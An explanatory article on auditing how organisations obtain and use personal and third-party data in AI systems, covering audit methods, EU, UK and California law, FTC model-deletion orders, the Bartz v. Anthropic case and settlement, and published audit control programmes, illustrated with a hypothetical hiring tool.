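# Auditing personal data and third-party data in AI systems: consent, provenance and data-use controls

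## What an audit of data in an AI system examines

An audit of data in an AI system is an independent check on how an organisation obtained the data that the system contains or receives, and on whether it uses that data as the law, its contracts and its own rules permit. Most of the difficulty lies with personal data and third-party data. Personal data is any information about an identified or identifiable living person, such as a CV or a customer's chat history. Third-party data is data that the organisation licensed, bought, scraped from websites, or received from a vendor or customer, rather than created itself or collected from its own users. Some data is both, such as a purchased file of professional profiles.

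### Criteria, evidence, findings and opinion

Audits of data in AI systems take their vocabulary from older branches of auditing. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, defines the basic terms in its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026). Criteria are the requirements the organisation is audited against, such as a statute, a contract clause or its own policy. Evidence is records, statements of fact and other information that are relevant to the criteria and that someone else could verify. A finding is the result of comparing the evidence with a criterion, and it records either conformity or nonconformity. The conclusion, which many auditors call an opinion, is the auditor's overall judgement based on all the findings.

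Suppose a company's policy is to delete rejected applicants' CVs after twelve months. An auditor randomly selects forty CVs from its hiring model's training data, checks each application date, and finds six that the company should have deleted before training began. The policy is the criterion, the dated CVs are the evidence, and the six overdue CVs are the finding. The auditor's opinion might be that the deletion procedure is not very reliable. Auditors' general term for what they provide is assurance, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (2024) defines as a statement meant to raise confidence in an organisation's governance, risk management and control processes, measured against established criteria.

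Most audits test samples, such as forty CVs, because auditors have limited time. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator until the Information Commission replaced it on 30 September 2026, acknowledges in its guide to AI audits that an inspection of three to five days cannot be conclusive. Sampling also depends on having a complete list to sample from. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the most advanced AI developers, uses the term "completeness problem" for the need to confirm that the company has disclosed every relevant system and training run. An auditor who receives a list of nine datasets can test all nine and still miss a tenth that the company left off the list. The audit scope, which is the agreed list of systems, periods and questions that the audit covers, is therefore important.

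The people who carry out a risk assessment ask what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, and they usually work for the organisation that wants to go ahead. The main example here is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which European and UK law requires before high-risk uses of personal data. An auditor instead compares what the organisation actually does with what it ought to do, and may find, for example, that a training set is full of names that a careful assessment promised to strip from CVs. The ICO asks for an organisation's impact assessments before the audit begins and uses them to decide where to look.

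Someone who evaluates a model by sending it questions may discover that it reproduces a person's phone number. But the evaluator cannot tell from the answers whether that person consented, whether a licence covered the source, or who approved buying the data, because the model does not contain those facts. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the wider mistake of judging a whole organisation from one component in isolation.

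### Whether a control would work, and whether it did

A control is a rule, procedure or technical measure meant to prevent or detect a particular failure. Auditors test both its design effectiveness, which is whether it would work if competent people followed it, and its operating effectiveness, which is whether they did follow it. *AS 2201*, a financial audit standard from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), gives the fullest account of this distinction. It also ranks audit methods by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily produce, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, which is never enough on its own, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again.

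An auditor could test data controls in the same way. For example, a company might say that a script removes the CVs of everyone who has objected to their use before each training run. The auditor would test the design by checking whether the script also covers backup copies and whether it can match a person who applied under two spellings of a name. To test the operation, the auditor would inspect the script's run records, take a sample of objections and run the script again. Under AS 2201, a control can count as effective despite an occasional deviation. That tolerance suits data rights less well than company accounts, where small errors may not matter to the total, because each missed record means that the company ignored a person's objection.

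An auditor who reads only a company's policies can miss failures in how they are carried out. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2017 breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies but left known software vulnerabilities unpatched until attackers exploited them.

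### Who audits, and with what powers

What auditors can establish depends on what they can demand to see and on the legal role of the organisation they are auditing. In European and UK data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor acts on the controller's instructions. One company can be both. For example, a vendor that runs a language model on an employer's CVs only to return summaries is a processor for that work. If it keeps the CVs to improve its own model, it becomes a controller for that use because it has chosen the purpose itself.

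Internal auditors work for the organisation, or for a firm that it hires, and report to the board. As Gomez and colleagues point out, the profession expects them to have unrestricted access to data, records, systems and staff, which outsiders cannot take for granted. AI companies have reason to hesitate over granting such access, because a leak of model weights or training methods could do great harm, so Gomez and colleagues discuss compromises such as isolated workspaces and time-limited access. Internal audit is weakest on credibility, because auditors recruited from technical teams may check controls they helped to design, and companies rarely share the results externally, as Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) observe in *Can AI be Auditable?*.

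Companies apply to outside certification bodies for certificates showing that they meet a standard or legal requirement, and normally have to open their records to get one. The EU's AI Act gives more definite rights to notified bodies, the assessors that member states designate under it. According to the European Commission's online text of *Annex VII*, a notified body has full access to the training, validation and testing data where its task requires it. It can access the model's parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. If the training data does not meet the Act's requirement, the body refuses the certificate and the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. Few hiring tools will go through this assessment, however, because Article 43 leaves employment systems to the provider's own internal check.

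Under the *Data Protection Act 2018, Section 146*, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) may require a controller or processor to let its staff enter premises, copy documents, examine equipment and observe the processing of personal data. Since 5 February 2026, it may also require the organisation to commission and pay for a report from an approved person. The UK government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025) explains that investigators sometimes need highly technical information, such as how a particular encryption system works. Information about a training pipeline would seem to fit the same description. Except in urgent cases or where a breach is suspected, an organisation that appeals need not comply until the appeal ends. In practice, most of the ICO's audits have been consensual, with the scope settled in consultation with the organisation, and the public sees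 only an executive summary.

Contracts determine how much access customers and independent evaluators have. Where the customer is a controller and the supplier its processor, Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the contract to allow for audits and inspections. Independent evaluators negotiate case by case, and most get what Brundage and colleagues call black-box access, which lets them query the model and read its answers. White-box access would add the model's weights, architecture and training data. Evaluators can also do a partial review from documents. Gomez and colleagues describe how METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of its gpt-oss-120b model from written descriptions of the method. METR could recommend changes to the method but could not check the model itself.

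### The path of data through a system

Financial auditors often begin with a walkthrough. They follow one transaction from its origin through the company's systems to the accounts, and question the staff at each step where it is processed. According to PCAOB guidance, this is often the best way to find the points where a control is missing. The method works just as well for data, and the example here follows a single CV.

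A company may get a CV from the applicant or a recruitment agency, or it may buy a file of profiles that includes the applicant. The CV or profile is personal data in each case, and it often names people who did not apply, such as referees. A purchased or scraped file is also third-party data and comes with the seller's or website's terms.

Engineers then remove duplicates and unreadable files, strip out names or addresses, and add labels such as "hired" or "rejected". Labelling can spread personal data, because outside contractors who do it receive copies. The labels they return are also third-party data. Verma and colleagues report that poor documentation hides labelling errors and malpractice, especially in datasets from outside vendors. If nobody keeps the link between a cleaned record and its original, engineers cannot tell which cleaned record to delete when someone later asks them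 to delete a CV.

In training, software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions fit the data. Once the CV has influenced those numbers, an engineer cannot delete it from the model like a row in a database, although the model may still be able to reproduce fragments of the text. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller and more specific set of data, often a company's own records or a customer's. The resulting model reflects both sets of data. The company knows its own CVs, but it usually cannot inspect the data another developer used to build the original model.

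In retrieval, the system responds to a question by searching a store of documents and copying relevant passages into the prompt, the text the model receives. The store may hold personal files, licensed reports or both. The documents stay there, so the company can correct or delete one and the next search will reflect the change. The data is hardest to predict at the prompt stage. A recruiter may paste in a CV, a colleague's email or a page from a subscription database, and if the model runs on a vendor's servers, all of it leaves the company. Prompts, uploaded files and retrieved passages make up the input data, as distinct from the training data that shaped the model's parameters.

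Most systems also log prompts and answers, for security and to trace faults, and the vendor may keep a second set of logs. Logs accumulate personal and licensed material that nobody set out to collect, and they can remain after the originals are deleted. When developers train the next version of a model on these logs, input data becomes training data. A CV that a recruiter pasted in for one summary then influences the answers other users receive, and the auditor has to check again whether anyone permitted that use.

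### Three questions about the same data

An audit examines whether a company may hold the data, where the data came from and what the company may do with it. A company that describes a dataset as cleared has often established only one of these. Whether it may hold personal data depends on a legal ground, meaning a basis on which the law permits the use, such as consent. For third-party data, it depends on a licence or another contract. Purchased profiles need both, because a seller can license its database but cannot consent on behalf of the people in it. The auditor also checks the data's provenance, which is its documented origin, the permissions attached to it and the changes made to it since. To determine what the company may do with the data, the auditor looks for limits on purpose, access and retention, and for controls that enforce them.

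Permission to hold personal data does not cover every use of it. In a hypothetical case, an employer lawfully keeps a rejected applicant's CV for six months in case of a discrimination claim, and during that time an engineer trains a ranking model on it. The possible claim justifies keeping the CV but does not by itself justify the training. Some new uses are easier to justify. According to the ICO's guidance *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), UK organisations may now assume that certain re-uses, such as disclosure for archiving in the public interest, are compatible with the original purpose.

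In another case, a developer scrapes health forums and records the address, date and time of every page. Its provenance records are excellent, but it has no legal ground for holding the pages' contents. A third company has a signed licence for a set of profiles and restricts them to the one use the licence names. Its use controls pass, but the seller cannot show how it obtained the profiles. Missing provenance tends to undermine the legal ground for holding the data too, since a seller cannot pass on rights it never had, and the company may have to reassess whether it can hold the profiles at all.

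### A hypothetical hiring tool

Northmoor Logistics is a hypothetical company that hires warehouse and office staff in the UK and Ireland. It has built a tool that ranks applicants and writes a short summary of each for the recruiter. Northmoor trained the ranking model on past applicants' CVs and the hiring decisions, and on a licensed set of professional profiles, from which the model learned how job titles and skills relate. To produce the summaries, the tool sends each new CV to a language model that a vendor trained and runs. Northmoor logs the prompts and the answers. Its board has asked for an audit of the data, and the auditor's opening notes follow.

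| Data | Where it enters | May Northmoor hold it? | Where did it come from? | What may Northmoor do with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants' CVs | Training, prompts, logs | Which legal ground covers applicants who applied before the tool existed? | Mostly the applicants; some came through agencies | Does permission to fill a vacancy extend to training a model? |
| Licensed profiles | Training | There is a licence, but which legal ground covers the people listed? | The seller names only "public and partner sources" | The licence allows "internal analytics"; does that include training? |
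| Vendor's language model | Summaries of new CVs | Is the vendor purely a processor for the CVs it receives? | Northmoor cannot inspect the model's training data | Does the vendor keep the prompts, or train on them? |

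## Why personal and third-party data entered audit scope

Most of the questions in Northmoor's table come from a statute, a regulator's order or a lawsuit that could require a company to produce evidence about its data. These sources differ in what the company has to prove. European data protection law mainly concerns why a company may hold personal data and what it does with that data, while the largest American copyright case depended on how the company obtained its copies of books.

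### Europe: the burden of proof

Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires a controller to follow the regulation's basic principles and to be able to demonstrate that it does. These principles include having a legal ground for using data, collecting it for specified purposes and deleting it on time. The UK kept the same rule after leaving the EU. If a regulator asks Northmoor why it trained a model on CVs from 2019, Northmoor bears the burden of proof. It would need the privacy notice that applicants saw in 2019 and its reasons for thinking that its legal ground, such as consent or legitimate interests, covered training. A company that behaved well but kept no records still breaches this duty. Breaches of Article 5 can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

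The GDPR leaves the controller to work out which records would be convincing. The AI Act is more specific for the systems it classes as high-risk, which include tools that rank job applicants. Under Article 10, the provider's data governance must cover how it collected, labelled and cleaned the data, where the data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose.

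Most of Article 10 is about data quality, and a company could satisfy much of it with data it had no right to hold. The exception is the wording on the data's origin and the original purpose of collection. Northmoor would have to record that applicants sent in their CVs to get a particular job, which makes it harder to overlook that training a model is a different purpose. It would also have to record an origin for its licensed profiles, and the seller's description, "public and partner sources", would probably not be enough.

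### Which AI Act duties apply now

Article 10 does not yet apply. The EU had planned to apply it to hiring tools from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier, postponed it. The law firm Cooley identifies the amendment as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, explains that the delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to finish the technical standards for high-risk systems. A provider that follows the published standards will be presumed to comply with the Act.

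The Commission had wanted the duties to take effect only after it confirmed that standards were available. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the Council and the European Parliament rejected this in favour of fixed dates. The duties will therefore begin on schedule even if the standards are late again, and auditors may then have to work from the wording of Article 10 alone.

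| AI Act duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Copyright policy and training-data summary, for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Copyright policy and training-data summary, for general-purpose models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Article 10, for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
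| Article 10, for high-risk AI embedded in products, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin get further relief. They have to comply only once their design changes significantly, as Cuatrecasas notes, so Northmoor could keep using its present tool in Ireland after December 2027 without meeting Article 10. It is less clear whether retraining the tool on new CVs would count as a significant change, so an auditor would want dated records of each redesign and training run. National Law Review warns organisations against treating the omnibus as a broad pause, and that seems right for personal data, because the GDPR applies to Northmoor's CVs throughout.

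The omnibus also loosened one rule about data. To find out whether a hiring model disadvantages an ethnic group, the developer usually needs to know some applicants' ethnicity, which is special category data. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a wider legal basis for this processing among the omnibus's main changes.

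In a paper summarised in Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, argues that Article 10's exceptions from purpose limitation and from the rules on sensitive data weaken those rules where people need them most. Yet without some exception, a developer could comply with data protection law by never finding out whether its model discriminates. Supporters and critics of the exceptions should both want evidence that data gathered for bias testing was used only for that purpose, and an auditor can look for it in access records and deletion logs.

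Korff also welcomes the withdrawal of a separate proposal to change the GDPR's definition of personal data, but warns that efforts to revive it continue. Changing that definition would affect audits more than any postponed deadline, because the GDPR does not apply to data outside it.

### General-purpose models

Article 53 applies to companies that provide general-purpose models, such as the language model that writes Northmoor's summaries. A provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content, using a template from the Commission's AI Office. The template calls for the names of large public datasets and a list of the internet domains from which the provider scraped the most content.

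This gives Northmoor some information about a model it cannot inspect. But the provider writes the summary itself, and a list of domains does not identify the people or works on their pages. An auditor with access to the provider could compare the list with its crawling logs, but Northmoor's auditor can check little more than whether the summary exists and agrees with the vendor's other statements. The AI Office is better placed to ask for more, and Orrick reports that the omnibus expands the Office's enforcement role.

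### California: disclosure and assessment

California has a similar disclosure law, AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that make generative AI systems available to the public in California, if they released or substantially modified the system on or after 1 January 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must cover, among other things, the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material.

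The law is useful to auditors because it makes the developer's public statements a criterion, though it does not require the developer to have permission for the data and contains no penalty of its own. If the website describes a dataset as free of personal information and the auditor finds home addresses in a sample, the discrepancy is a finding even if the law allows the developer to use the data.

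The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on risk assessments and audits took effect on 1 January 2026. They cover larger businesses and those that trade in personal information. A business must complete a risk assessment before it uses personal information to train automated technology for significant decisions about people, such as hiring. For activities that began before 2026 and are still going on, the deadline is 31 December 2027. The business must send the agency summary information about its assessments by 1 April 2028, and produce the full reports within 30 days if the agency or the attorney general asks for them.

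The same regulations require some businesses to commission annual cybersecurity audits from a qualified and independent professional, who may be an employee. The first reports are due on 1 April 2028 from businesses with annual revenue above $100 million, a year later from those with at least $50 million, and in 2030 from the rest. Auditors will look at inventories of personal information, retention schedules and the oversight of vendors, all of which would help someone trace training data. However, the audits are of security, so a business could pass with a well-protected dataset that it should never have collected.

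### Orders to delete models

A 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, showed that a company could lose its models over improperly obtained data. The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos, along with the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos.

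In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. They had marketed a weight-loss app to children as young as eight and, according to the complaint, collected their data without parents' permission. The companies paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. The FTC used the same remedy in December 2023 against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid also had to tell third parties to delete the face images and anything they had developed from them.

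These were settlements, so no court tested whether the FTC could have imposed model deletion on a company that fought the case. They still gave careful companies a reason to want proof of whose data went into which model. With that proof, a developer might be able to limit deletion to one model, but if it had mixed all its data together and kept no records, it could find it hard to argue that it should keep any of its models.

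### Bartz v. Anthropic: one book, two routes

In August 2024 the authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, for copying their books without permission. The US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in its *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from the pirate collections Books3, Library Genesis (LibGen) and the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). In 2024 it began buying millions of print books, which its contractors cut apart, scanned and threw away. Anthropic put the pirated and scanned files into one central library that it meant to keep forever, and engineers copied selections from it to train models.

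US copyright law permits some copying as fair use. Courts weigh the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Judge William Alsup first had to decide whether Anthropic had made one use of the books or several. Anthropic argued that training was the only use and that everything else it did with the books served that purpose. The authors argued that building a permanent library was a separate use. Alsup agreed with them, largely because Anthropic had kept books even after deciding never to train on them.

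He then found that the training itself was fair use. He considered it highly transformative because Anthropic copied the books to build a system that writes new text, much as a person reads to learn to write. It mattered that the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy, and he noted that their case would be different if it had. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, for a narrower reason. Anthropic had paid for each paper copy and destroyed it after scanning it, so the number of copies did not grow, and there was no evidence that it had shared the digital copies outside the company.

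No such defence applied to the pirated library. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025) quotes Alsup's observation that "No authorized copies existed from which Anthropic made its first copies." He added that not every copy was necessary for training or used for it. Buying a book later did not undo the earlier download, although it might reduce the damages. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) notes that the court did not decide whether downloading from a pirate site could be fair use if the copies were used for training. Alsup made it clear that he doubted it.

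Two days later, in Kadrey v. Meta, another judge of the same court, Vince Chhabria, disagreed that acquiring a book is a separate act that needs its own justification. He assessed Meta's downloads from pirate libraries in light of their eventual purpose, which was training, and ruled on the evidence before him that the training was fair use. A fair use defense can also fail at the training stage. In Thomson Reuters v. Ross, which Alsup distinguished from his own case, a Delaware court had ruled against a company that trained a legal search tool on a competitor's material. An auditor cannot settle these disputes, but a company's lawyers will need to know how it acquired its data whichever view prevails.

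Bartz's novel *The Herd* illustrates the auditor's problem. Anthropic held five pirated copies of it and at least one copy scanned from a book it had bought. The text is essentially the same in each, as is what a model could learn from it, but only the pirated copies exposed the company to damages. To tell the copies apart, an auditor would need purchase invoices, scanning records, download logs, and records linking each training copy to the library file it came from.

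The link between library and training copies became an issue in the case. Anthropic argued that its downloads were reasonably necessary for training, but resisted putting on the record which copies it had trained on. It had given the authors a spreadsheet showing the composition of its training mixes, then took it back. Since a company that claims fair use has to prove it, Alsup held the gaps in the record against Anthropic. A controller under Article 5(2) is in much the same position, although the two rules come from unrelated branches of law.

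### The settlement and its present state

The parties settled before trial. In July 2026 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the agreement (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Anthropic is to pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 a work before fees and costs, four times the usual statutory minimum of $750. The list is far shorter than the seven million downloads partly because many files were duplicates and the class covered only books from LibGen and PiLiMi that had a standard identifier and a timely US copyright registration. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) describes the sum as the largest recovery ever in a copyright infringement suit.

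Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic also had to destroy the files it had downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, and every copy made from them, within 30 days of final judgment. It could keep its scanned books. The agreement provides for written certification to the authors' lawyers and exempts files that Anthropic has a legal duty to preserve. That exemption may matter because the same files could be evidence in other suits. Owners of 1,802 works validly opted out on time, and Writer Beware reports that about 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have brought their own suits. An auditor checking the deletion would therefore have to ask which files remain under a legal hold and who can still open them.

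Anthropic also represented in the agreement that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training corpus of any large language model it had released commercially. This is easy to miss in news coverage such as the Associated Press (2026) report that Anthropic had used pirated copies to train its Claude chatbot. Alsup's order had described engineers training various models on parts of both collections. The order and Anthropic's statement can both be accurate if those models were never released, but Anthropic's statement is a reader's only evidence for that. To verify it, an auditor would need a complete list of training runs and the data used in each. Anthropic did not mention Books3 in the statement.

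Some authors objected that the settlement left Anthropic's models in place. Martínez-Olguín rejected a request to delete them because it went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it. Anthropic therefore lost the files and kept the models, nearly the reverse of the outcome in the FTC cases. The settlement did not give Anthropic a licence, however. The authors gave up claims about Anthropic's copying and training up to 25 August 2025, but kept any claims about the models' outputs or later conduct, so the settlement would not protect Anthropic if it trained on a pirated copy of one of these books today.

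The agreement is now in effect. The Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), filed in September by the authors' lawyers, states that the only timely appeals concern legal fees. Authors and publishers claimed 449,731 of the works, and the first instalment is about $2,203.56 per claimed work. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website listed the week of 23 November 2026 as the expected date for the first payments, which cover about 70% of each award. Anthropic had until September 2027 to pay its last $450 million, but the agreement moves the deadline forward if the company raises at least $10 billion by going public. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reports that the company's share sale triggered this clause, making the money due within 30 days.

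No appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling on fair use, and it does not bind other judges. But the size of the settlement gives boards a reason to ask where their companies' data came from, even if their lawyers expect to win the argument that training is fair use.

### Whether auditors now check this more often

There is little published evidence that audits increasingly cover personal and third-party data, though the claim is plausible. Much of the evidence is advice to auditors. For example, Wolters Kluwer's *AI governance auditing explained* (2026) tells internal auditors to review the lawful basis for each use of AI and the lineage, privacy and retention of the data. It lists uncertain provenance among the main data risks. It also urges auditors to look for AI in purchased products such as HR platforms, since companies often use it there without realising.

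Wolters Kluwer, which sells audit software, has published guidance on what auditors ought to do, but the guidance doesn't count how many do it. Its complaint that boards and auditors face an "AI governance auditing deficit" suggests that many organisations have yet to audit their AI at all. Textbook authors have also widened the subject. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) distinguish seven states of information, from collected to acted upon, and argue that questions of provenance, legal basis and retention change with each.

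A survey repeated over several years could convincingly test whether personal and third-party data have entered audit scope, if it asked auditors whether their most recent AI audit had checked the legal ground for the data and traced its source. Surveys that ask whether AI is a major risk, or whether an organisation has an AI policy, cannot test this, because an auditor could answer yes to both without having examined any training data. The legal duties support only the narrower claim that companies have more to prove about their data than they did five years ago. Some of the audits those duties require have not yet produced reports, and California's reports, due in 2028, will be about security.

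## The controls that audit programmes ask for

At least five published programmes for auditing AI systems list controls on data. All five cover other subjects too, and their detail depends on who wrote them and for whom. The ICO wrote its programme for its own inspectors, so it follows UK data protection law closely. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, commissioned Gemma Galdon Clavell's *Checklist for AI Auditing* and published it in 2024. The checklist concentrates on bias but ties most of its questions about data to articles of the GDPR. The EDPB notes in a disclaimer that her views are not necessarily its own.

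ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. Organisations can be certified as meeting it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is a national edition with identical text.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has the longest list of controls, the AI Controls Matrix. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that version 1.1 includes a questionnaire of 320 questions and covers several roles, such as model provider, application provider and customer. Auditors get separate instructions for each role, so they would test the same control differently at Northmoor and at its language model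 vendor.

The last programme is for internal auditors. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) issued *Auditing Privacy and Data Protection Risks* in May 2026 to replace a 2012 edition. This optional guidance covers privacy in general, with a short part on AI.

### How an ICO audit proceeds

An ICO audit begins with a meeting where the inspectors and the organisation agree on its scope. The ICO lists thirteen possible areas: governance, contracts and third parties, staff training, data protection risk management, lawful basis, trade-offs, statistical accuracy, discrimination and bias, security and integrity, transparency, data minimisation, individual rights, and human review. Every audit covers the governance structure, but the agreed scope determines which other areas are included. A company could therefore correctly say that the ICO had audited its AI system even if the audit had not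 covered the lawful basis for its training data.

The inspectors then ask for documents, including privacy notices, impact assessments, technical specifications, risk registers and records of processing activities. They read these before the visit and may meet key staff, partly to judge whether the controls are well designed. During the audit they mainly interview people, often remotely, and watch them work on shared screens. They also look at selected examples of processing and test controls "where appropriate". The organisation draws up the interview schedule in consultation with the inspectors, which is practical but gives it some influence over whom they interview. At the end of each day the inspectors raise any concerns, and the organisation can provide more evidence while they are still there.

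A draft report usually follows within 10 to 15 working days. It gives an assurance rating for each area, lists the nonconformities and ranks the recommendations by priority. The organisation must accept, partly accept or reject each recommendation and write an action plan. The ICO warns that three to five days of auditing cannot be conclusive for systems that process a substantial volume of personal data, a description that fits most training sets.

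Much more detail became public in August 2023, when the ICO (2023) released its audit toolkit in reply to a freedom of information request. It withheld the completed audits, arguing that organisations would be less willing to cooperate if it disclosed what they had told it in confidence. For each control, the toolkit lists the objective, the risk if the control is missing, the signs an inspector should look for and the documents that might show the control is in place. Many objectives come in two versions, one for the "builder" of a system and one for the "buyer". The inspector records what the documents, interviews and tests showed about each control, then gives it a colour rating. The ICO described the toolkit as a working document, so its wording may have changed since 2023.

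### Legal ground and reuse

The toolkit's first control on lawful basis (the UK term for a legal ground) requires the organisation to have identified one "for each processing activity within the AI system". Northmoor would need separate entries for training the ranking model, summarising new CVs and keeping the logs, not a single entry for "recruitment". The ICO suggests checking these entries against privacy notices, a map of data flows, copies of consent statements and the log of who consented.

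If the organisation relies on legitimate interests, the inspector looks for a legitimate interests assessment (LIA) that is "clearly an honest review of the balance of interests". Two of the toolkit's other signs are easier to test than honesty: the organisation should have finished the LIA before processing began and consulted technical staff such as developers. An LIA that Northmoor's lawyers wrote a month after the first training run would fail on its date alone.

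The toolkit's seventh control on lawful basis most directly addresses training data. Builders need an approach to "ensure data has not been repurposed beyond its original purpose". The inspector looks for checks along the entire supply chain on the legal ground for the original collection, what people were told about the use of their data, and whether the ground has changed since. The toolkit's example of an inappropriate change is a developer relying on legitimate interests to use data that was collected with consent. Where a supplier relied on consent, the builder should have checked that the wording was "clear and granular enough" to allow training. Northmoor would struggle to meet this control for its licensed profiles, because nobody can trace the legal ground for data from unnamed "public and partner sources".

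Galdon Clavell also asks whether the organisation has identified legal grounds for the different stages of a system's life. She points out that training, operation and decision-making may be separate processing activities with different controllers. Her checklist has a table where the auditor records whether certain documents exist, including impact assessments, permissions to reuse data, data sharing agreements and ethics approvals. The organisation must supply a link to each document or justify its absence.

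The table makes gaps hard to hide, but a completed row shows only that a document exists. Suppose a hospital permitted a company to reuse scans for research, and the company trained a commercial product on them. The row would be complete, but the auditor would have to read the permission to discover that it did not cover the product.

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), auditors check whether an organisation regularly compares its actual processing with the purposes it has declared to people, and whether it assesses compatibility with those purposes before extending its use of the data. A separate control requires authorisation from the "data owners" before anyone copies live data into development or test environments. Elsewhere the guidelines use "data owner" for a role within the organisation. Northmoor's head of recruitment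 could therefore probably authorise a copy of the CVs without anyone asking the applicants, but an auditor should not mistake that approval for a legal ground.

None of the reference controls in ISO/IEC 42001 requires a legal ground for using data. The guidance on acquiring data comes closest, listing "data rights" in personal information and copyright among the details an organisation can record. The standard expects organisations to take account of legal requirements elsewhere, but it has no specific data control under which a certification auditor could ask what legal ground Northmoor has for training on a CV.

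According to the IIA, internal auditing "does not determine lawful purpose or business justification". At Northmoor, the internal auditor would therefore check that a suitable person had considered the legal ground and recorded a decision, and that engineers had followed it. This division of labour is sensible, since most auditors are not lawyers. But if the company's lawyers made a mistake, the auditor might still report that the control was working well.

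### Suppliers and licences

Under the ICO's toolkit, the parties should check before signing a supplier contract that "individuals have been informed how their data will be used" at each stage of the supply chain. The contract should set out what data the supplier processes, for what purpose and for how long. It should also require a processor to follow the controller's instructions and to delete or return the data at the end. After signing, the inspector looks for routine checks on the supplier. A clause giving Northmoor the right to audit its vendor is evidence of design, but there is little evidence of operation if Northmoor has never used the clause or checked the vendor another way.

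The ICO also wants these checks to catch what it calls role creep, when a party starts doing things its contract did not assign to it. If Northmoor's vendor started training on the CVs it summarises, the contract would still describe it as a processor, and an auditor who read only the contract would miss the change. The vendor's current terms of service and retention settings would be better evidence.

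The current public guidance, the ICO's *Contracts and third parties*, tells buyers to carry out due diligence on datasets as well as whole systems, and to seek guarantees about the source of the information. It presents these guarantees as a way to judge accuracy, so a buyer should also ask how the seller obtained the data and on what terms. The guidance lists a central log of contracts only as an option to consider, whereas the 2023 toolkit treated one as a sign of good contract management.

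Suppliers often pass data to their own suppliers, known as sub-processors. The Cloud Security Alliance asks customers to keep a master inventory of sub-processors, recording what data each can access and why. The auditor samples data transfers and checks that the supplier disclosed each sub-processor before processing began. This is a good test because it compares two dates, so a disclosure made even a week late is a clear finding. The IIA also includes employees' use of AI tools that the organisation has not approved, which procurement checks cannot catch. If a Northmoor recruiter pastes a CV into a personal chatbot account, there may be no contract for the auditor to review.

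The programmes are weakest on licences. None of their data controls explicitly requires a licence register, a list of every licensed dataset with its permitted uses, restrictions and expiry date. This is probably because the programmes grew out of data protection, security and quality management, while many disputes over training data concern copyright. Galdon Clavell's table of permissions and agreements comes close to a register, and the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors verify that data management follows contractual obligations. Without a register, an auditor would have to find the contracts one at a time, and might miss that Northmoor's profiles were licensed only for "internal analytics".

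### Inventories and provenance

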